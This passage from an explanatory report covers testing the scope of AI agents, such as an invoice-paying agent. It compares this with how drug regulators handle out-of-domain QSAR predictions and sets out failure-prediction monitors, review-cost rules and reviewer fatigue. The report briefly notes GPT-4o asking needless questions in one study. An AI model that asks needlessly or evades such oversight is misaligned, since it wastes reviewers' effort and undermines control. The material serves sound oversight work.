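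The share of out-of-scope requests that the detector catches is also uncertain. If it catches 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. If 1% of requests are out of scope, the company would have to review about 2,000 to find those 20, which is a good reason to write near and far test cases by hand.

### Difficult tasks and failing runs

Some detectors monitor the agent while it works and predict whether it will fail, with reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of this performance came from recognising hard tasks, so they studied collections of runs in which the same model had attempted the same task several times.

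As with the earlier forecasts of 90% for an easy task and 10% for a hard one, a predictor can have an AUROC of 0.90 over all runs but only 0.50 within each task. The overall score combines two kinds of comparison:

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

Here w is the share of all success–failure pairs in which both runs are of the same task. In that example, with ten runs of each task, 18 of the 100 pairs meet this condition, so w is 0.18. In a collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, w was only about 0.0007. The overall score is therefore almost no measure of whether a monitor can tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task. The same weakness allowed a constant prediction to score 0.715 because some agents were better than others.

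The table shows results for about 80,000 runs of three Llama models on coding tasks.

| What the predictor uses | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within the same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the model on that task | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

A predictor that uses no information from the run has the best overall score. Watching the run helps, but the benefit builds slowly and seems to be smaller with stronger models. On runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a more capable model, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 for the first 20 turns. In a comparison of 17 models, it was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models also differed in other ways, so capability may not be the cause.

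A test can also give a monitor information that it wouldn't have in use. Some researchers measure a monitor's performance a quarter of the way through each run, but nobody knows where that point is until the run ends. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published monitor, it scored 0.63 at the quarter point and 0.57 after a fixed but similar number of turns. A company should therefore test a monitor after a fixed number of turns or tool calls.

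The researchers then replayed recorded runs to see which information was worth acting on. With a budget of 2 million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for taking them in turn. In a separate test, stopping runs that a monitor predicted would fail brought no further gain. Stopping runs early began to help in that test only when the within-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, while real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. These thresholds come from replays of coding tasks, so they may be different for paying invoices.

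A detector that screens requests before the agent starts only has to tell tasks apart, so the invoice company can test it with one attempt per request. To test a monitor that stops payments midway, the company needs repeated attempts at the same invoices, and only invoices with both successes and failures provide evidence. If the agent has a 95% chance of paying a particular invoice correctly, ten attempts will include a failure only about 40% of the time, so the company would need many invoices to test the monitor.

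## Deciding what happens to a flagged task

When a detector stops a task, someone has to decide what to do with it, and drug companies face the same decision about chemicals outside a model's domain. Since 2014, they have worked under a common guideline, M7, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug rules between regions.

### Out-of-domain impurities in drugs

Drugs contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacture, and some of these impurities could cause cancer by damaging DNA. Under M7, a company with no laboratory results for an impurity can use two QSAR models to predict the result of the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. One model applies rules that experts wrote, and the other uses statistical patterns in past results. If both predict no mutations, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic. If either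 predicts mutations and an expert can't refute the prediction, the company tests the impurity or limits how much of it patients take, usually to 1.5 micrograms a day for long-term treatment.

An out-of-domain result leaves open whether an impurity is mutagenic. Under FDA's *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), guidance from the US drug regulator, a company needs further evidence before it can clear an impurity that one of the two models doesn't cover. An expert can compare the impurity with similar chemicals that have Ames test results, look for parts of the molecule that could react with DNA, or run another model of the same type that covers it.

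Out-of-domain results are common. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis of new drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, in which 18% of impurities had an out-of-domain result. Companies relied on expert knowledge for 70% of these impurities, used another model for 6%, tested or controlled 21%, and did nothing more about 3%.

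In two of the paper's case studies, impurities were classified using evidence that the original model didn't have. One impurity was out of domain because it contained a fragment missing from the training set. It was classified as non-mutagenic because the drug itself had tested negative and the impurity differed from it only by an unreactive hydroxyl group. In the other case, a second model gave an unclear result and highlighted one group of atoms. The most similar chemicals with that group were mutagens, so the impurity was classified as one too.

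Amberg and colleagues also collected predictions for 15,886 chemicals that companies had already put through the Ames test. About 17% were mutagens.

| Statistical model | Rule-based model | Chemicals | Share that were mutagens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |
| Out of domain | Negative | 2,027 | 11.8% |
| Out of domain | Out of domain | 1,558 | 11.8% |
| Out of domain | Positive | 296 | 36.2% |

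According to the FDA guidance, a mutagen is unlikely to be out of domain because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA. The table only partly supports this. Chemicals outside both domains were mutagens less often than average, but more than one in nine were still mutagens.

The other model's prediction was more informative than the flag. The statistical model's score was also useful out of domain. When the rule-based model's prediction was negative and the statistical model gave a probability of mutations below 20%, 8.8% of the chemicals were mutagens, close to the rate when both models' predictions were negative. These rates may not apply to impurities in general, because companies have mostly tested impurities they already suspected.

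### What it means to overturn a flag

The UK Committee on Mutagenicity's February 2026 guidance recommends a thorough expert review of out-of-domain results. It cites a 2021 study by Jayasekara and colleagues in which reviewers overturned 75% of such results. *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential*, a summary by Lhasa Limited, which sells one of the models used, reports that the study covered 1,002 drug impurities. The FDA combined predictions from three models, and expert review changed 26% of the results. Reviewers downgraded 24% of positive predictions and upgraded 4.6% of negative ones.

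An out-of-domain result contains no prediction to reverse, so "overturned" presumably means that the reviewers reached a positive or negative conclusion themselves. Neither the guidance nor Lhasa's summary reports how many out-of-domain results the 75% is based on, or what share reviewers judged harmless. Amberg and colleagues describe an earlier FDA analysis of 519 impurities that gives such a breakdown for indeterminate results. Reviewers changed 61% of these to negative and 11% to positive, and left 28% unchanged.

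The 75% could mean that the domain checks are too cautious and flag many chemicals that an expert can easily judge, or that reviewers dismiss flags too readily. The FDA's reviewers had less reason than the manufacturer to clear an impurity, which makes the second explanation less likely. But the figure is consistent with both, because it doesn't show how often the reviewers were right.

Laboratory results for the chemicals that reviewers cleared would help settle the question. The 2021 study compared its conclusions with known Ames results for only 36 chemicals. A smaller study, *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, reports results for 17 ambiguous chemicals. The combined software gave 14 clear answers and got 5 right, while the experts gave 16 and got 11 right. The software placed two chemicals out of domain, and the experts left none there.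 But two of the eight chemicals the experts called harmless were mutagens. Expert review improved on the software here, but 17 chemicals are too few to show how often experts wrongly clear an impurity.

A company can collect better evidence about its own reviewers by also testing the agent on the tasks they hold back. Suppose reviewers judge 75 of 100 flagged invoices safe for the agent and hold back 25, and the agent then attempts all 100 in a copy of the ledger. If it fails on 4 of the 75 and 12 of the 25, the detector flagged too many safe invoices and the reviewers sorted the invoices well. If it fails on 30 of the 75 and 10 of the 25, the failure rate is 40% in both groups, so the reviewers are dismissing real warnings and can't tell which invoices are safe.

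### Options for a flagged task

A company that uses an agent has options that closely resemble the drug companies'. It can have a person review the flagged task or another agent attempt it. It can also try the task in a copy of its systems, much as a laboratory tests an impurity. Or it can let the agent proceed with limits, for example by preparing a payment that an accountant must release. This is similar to controlling an impurity by treating it as a mutagen and keeping the dose low.

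An agent has options that a chemist lacks. It can decline the task, ask the user a question or gather more evidence with read-only tools. Reading data is usually the easiest first step. For example, if a detector flags an invoice because the supplier's name is unfamiliar, a ledger search may show that a known supplier has changed its name.

Asking helps only if the person asked knows the answer and has no reason to lie. If a fraudster sent the €2,300 invoice with the new bank account, a reply to the sender's email address will reach the fraudster, who will confirm the account. Someone should instead call the supplier on the number already in the ledger.

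Passing the task to another agent helps only if that agent's own tests cover it. The FDA guidance similarly requires that a prediction from an additional QSAR model fall within that model's domain. Even then, the Committee on Mutagenicity recommends expert review, because both models may make the same mistake.

### When a review is worth its cost

Amberg and colleagues argue that the effort spent on a flagged impurity should depend on how likely it is to be a mutagen. For an agent, a company can turn this into a rule by comparing the expected cost of a failure with the cost of a review. If a failure costs €200, a review costs €10 and p is the agent's chance of failure, the agent should act alone only when

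p × €200 < €10

which means that p must be below 5%. This assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If reviewers catch only 80%, a review prevents less harm, and the cut-off rises to 10/(200 × 0.8), or 6.25%.

The company can apply the rule to the four requests in its scope statement:

| Request | Evidence about the chance of failure | Cost of a failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,240 invoice for office supplies, six lines | 20 failures in 400 short invoices (5%) | €200 | Review, unless another check lowers the risk |
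| Credit note for 900 Swiss francs | No tests | At least €200 | Pass to an accountant and keep as a test case |
| Renegotiating the cleaning contract | No tests and no definition of success | Unknown | Decline and refer to the purchasing team |
| €2,300 invoice with a new bank account | No tests with conflicting details | Up to €2,300 | Hold the payment and call the supplier |

The office supplies invoice is inside the validated scope, but the agent's failure rate on short invoices is exactly 5%, so letting it act alone costs €10 on average, the same as a review. The company has tested the agent's failure rate on in-scope tasks, but that rate may still be too high for the agent to work alone. On invoices with more than ten lines, the rate is 20% and the expected loss is €40, so a review is worth the cost. If the company found that the agent failed on only 3% of the short invoices on which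 five plans agreed, the expected loss on those would fall to €6 and the agent could pay them alone.

The company can't use the rule to let the agent process the credit note, because it has no failure rate to put into the rule. The agent's own forecast is a poor substitute until the company has checked such forecasts on credit notes.

For the invoice with the new bank account, the company could lose the full €2,300 by paying a fraudster. The chance of failure would then have to be below 10/2,300, or 0.43%. The company would need about 690 tests without a failure to support that claim, so calling the supplier is much cheaper than testing.

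### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

A company can also choose its review policy by experiment. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method that starts with a target success rate for the agent and its human reviewers together. The company runs the agent on representative cases and finds the cheapest review policy that meets the target. It then tests that policy, without changing it, on separate cases.

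The policy was applied to 16 agent systems and 750 audits of patient records. One audit question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence score, and the policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. At €10 a review, that difference would cost €960 per 1,000 cases, which a company comparing only the success rates would have missed. The target was modest, since a system that just meets it still gets almost a quarter of cases wrong.

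Recorded runs are enough to test a policy that reviews finished work, because the review doesn't change what the agent did. Chatrath and colleagues point out that recorded runs aren't enough to test policies that interrupt the agent. If the invoice agent stops to ask about a bank account, the answer changes its next steps, so the company has to run or simulate the task again.

### Reviewers and false alarms

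People often dismiss warnings when they see too many. In a 2006 review of hospital prescribing systems, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Like the 75% for impurities, these figures don't show how many of the decisions were wrong.

Under the cost rule, reviewing flagged tasks can be worthwhile even when most flags are false alarms, provided reviewers catch enough of the failures. When 1% of requests are out of scope, the detector described earlier raises about 58 flags per 1,000 requests, of which 8 are correct. Reviewing them all costs €580. If the agent would fail on half of the 8 out-of-scope requests and on 5% of the other 50, it would fail 6.5 times on average, at a cost of €1,300. The reviews therefore save a net €720 if staff catch every failure, but they lose money if tired reviewers catch fewer than 45% of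 them.

A reviewer who dismissed every one of these flags would be right about the scope six times in seven, so the company shouldn't judge reviewers by how often they are right. It can instead add a few invoices with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Each flag should also include the reason for it. A reviewer who sees "bank account differs from ledger" and both account numbers knows what to check, while one who sees only "novelty score 0.93" may approve the invoice because it looks normal.

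Agents can cause the same fatigue by asking too often, as GPT-4o did in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests when it had only written rules to follow. The researchers' runtime checkpoints would probably reduce needless questions.

### Widening the scope

Flagged tasks help a company decide what to test next. For each one, the company should record the task's features, the score, the reviewer's decision and reason, and the correct outcome. The FDA similarly keeps a searchable database of structures and past assessments for drug impurities, and its reviewers can reuse a report that is less than two years old (Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues, 2020, *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions*).

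Suppose the log shows that credit notes in euros arrive every week. Accountants keep processing them while the agent attempts the same ones in a copy of the ledger. If the agent handles 59 without a failure, enough to support a claim that its failure rate is below 5%, the company can add credit notes in euros to the scope statement and to the detector's reference and calibration tasks. Credit notes in Swiss francs still need their own tests.

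The company shouldn't widen the scope just because reviewers keep approving flagged credit notes. An approval records what a reviewer expected, so the company still has to check whether the agent got the entry right.

QSAR vendors widen a model's domain by adding chemicals with known results to its training set. Hasselgren and colleagues ran successive versions of several models on 3,367 chemicals that resembled drug impurities. The table shows the results for a statistical model from the software company Leadscope.

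| Year of version | Chemicals in the training set | Test chemicals out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,579 | 245 (7.3%) |
| 2013 | 3,979 | 162 (4.8%) |
| 2018 | 9,189 | 69 (2.0%) |

The larger training set probably explains much of the drop, though Leadscope also changed the chemical features the model uses. The table shows that the model covered more chemicals, but the test chemicals had no Ames results, so it can't show whether the new predictions were right. Instem, which now owns Leadscope, notes that a wider domain is valuable only if the new data are reliable and the model still predicts well.

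The number of flags can also change because a vendor changes what it checks. Lhasa's rule-based model had no out-of-domain results in 2013 and 102 in 2014, when it began to report parts of a molecule that were missing from its reference data. Hasselgren and colleagues counted these results as out of domain, though Lhasa doesn't call them that. A company whose agent never raises a flag should find out whether anything is checking for unfamiliar tasks.

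Vendors still widen domains this way. For *Leadscope Model Applier™ v2026*, Instem added newly approved drugs and public chemicals that resemble drug companies' confidential ones. Drug companies can also add their own tested chemicals to a model. Amberg and colleagues report that adding the drug itself, or a chemical from its manufacture, is often enough to bring related impurities into the domain. This can occasionally change a prediction, so the company may need to document the addition and show that the revised model still meets the OECD principles.

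A company can sometimes widen an agent's scope just by running new tests. If it also adds instructions for credit notes to the agent's prompt, it has a new agent, and the old success rate on invoices may no longer hold.

### Testing again after a change

Chemists don't rerun every prediction when a vendor updates a model. Hasselgren and colleagues combined pairs of models and compared the 2014 versions with the 2018 versions. On average, only about 2% of the chemicals changed from negative to positive. They concluded that companies don't need to rerun predictions after an update unless they have a specific reason. The FDA generally treats a prediction as current for two years and recommends rerunning predictions before first applying to sell a drug.

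Some updates do reveal a danger that earlier versions missed. After researchers found that a group of chemicals called aryl boronic acids could cause mutations, Lhasa added a rule for them in 2013, which changed several predictions from negative to positive. A company that knew about the discovery could recheck only the impurities in that group.

A company should test its agent again after any change to the model, prompt or tools. Hasselgren and colleagues could measure the effect of an update because they had run both versions on the same chemicals, but the company has no such comparison until it reruns its own tests. Even small changes can have large effects. In Lei and colleagues' study, a one-sentence reminder halved the share of in-scope questions that Gemma-3 27B accepted.

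A test of an updated agent should compare the old and new versions task by task, because an unchanged success rate can hide new failures. Suppose an updated invoice agent succeeds on 20 of the 40 tests that the old version failed, but fails on 20 that the old version passed. Its success rate is still 92%, but if the new failures include all 12 duplicate invoices, the agent now pays every duplicate it receives.

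The company can keep using the old version until the new one has passed the tests. If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, the company has no tested agent and should send every payment to a person for approval.
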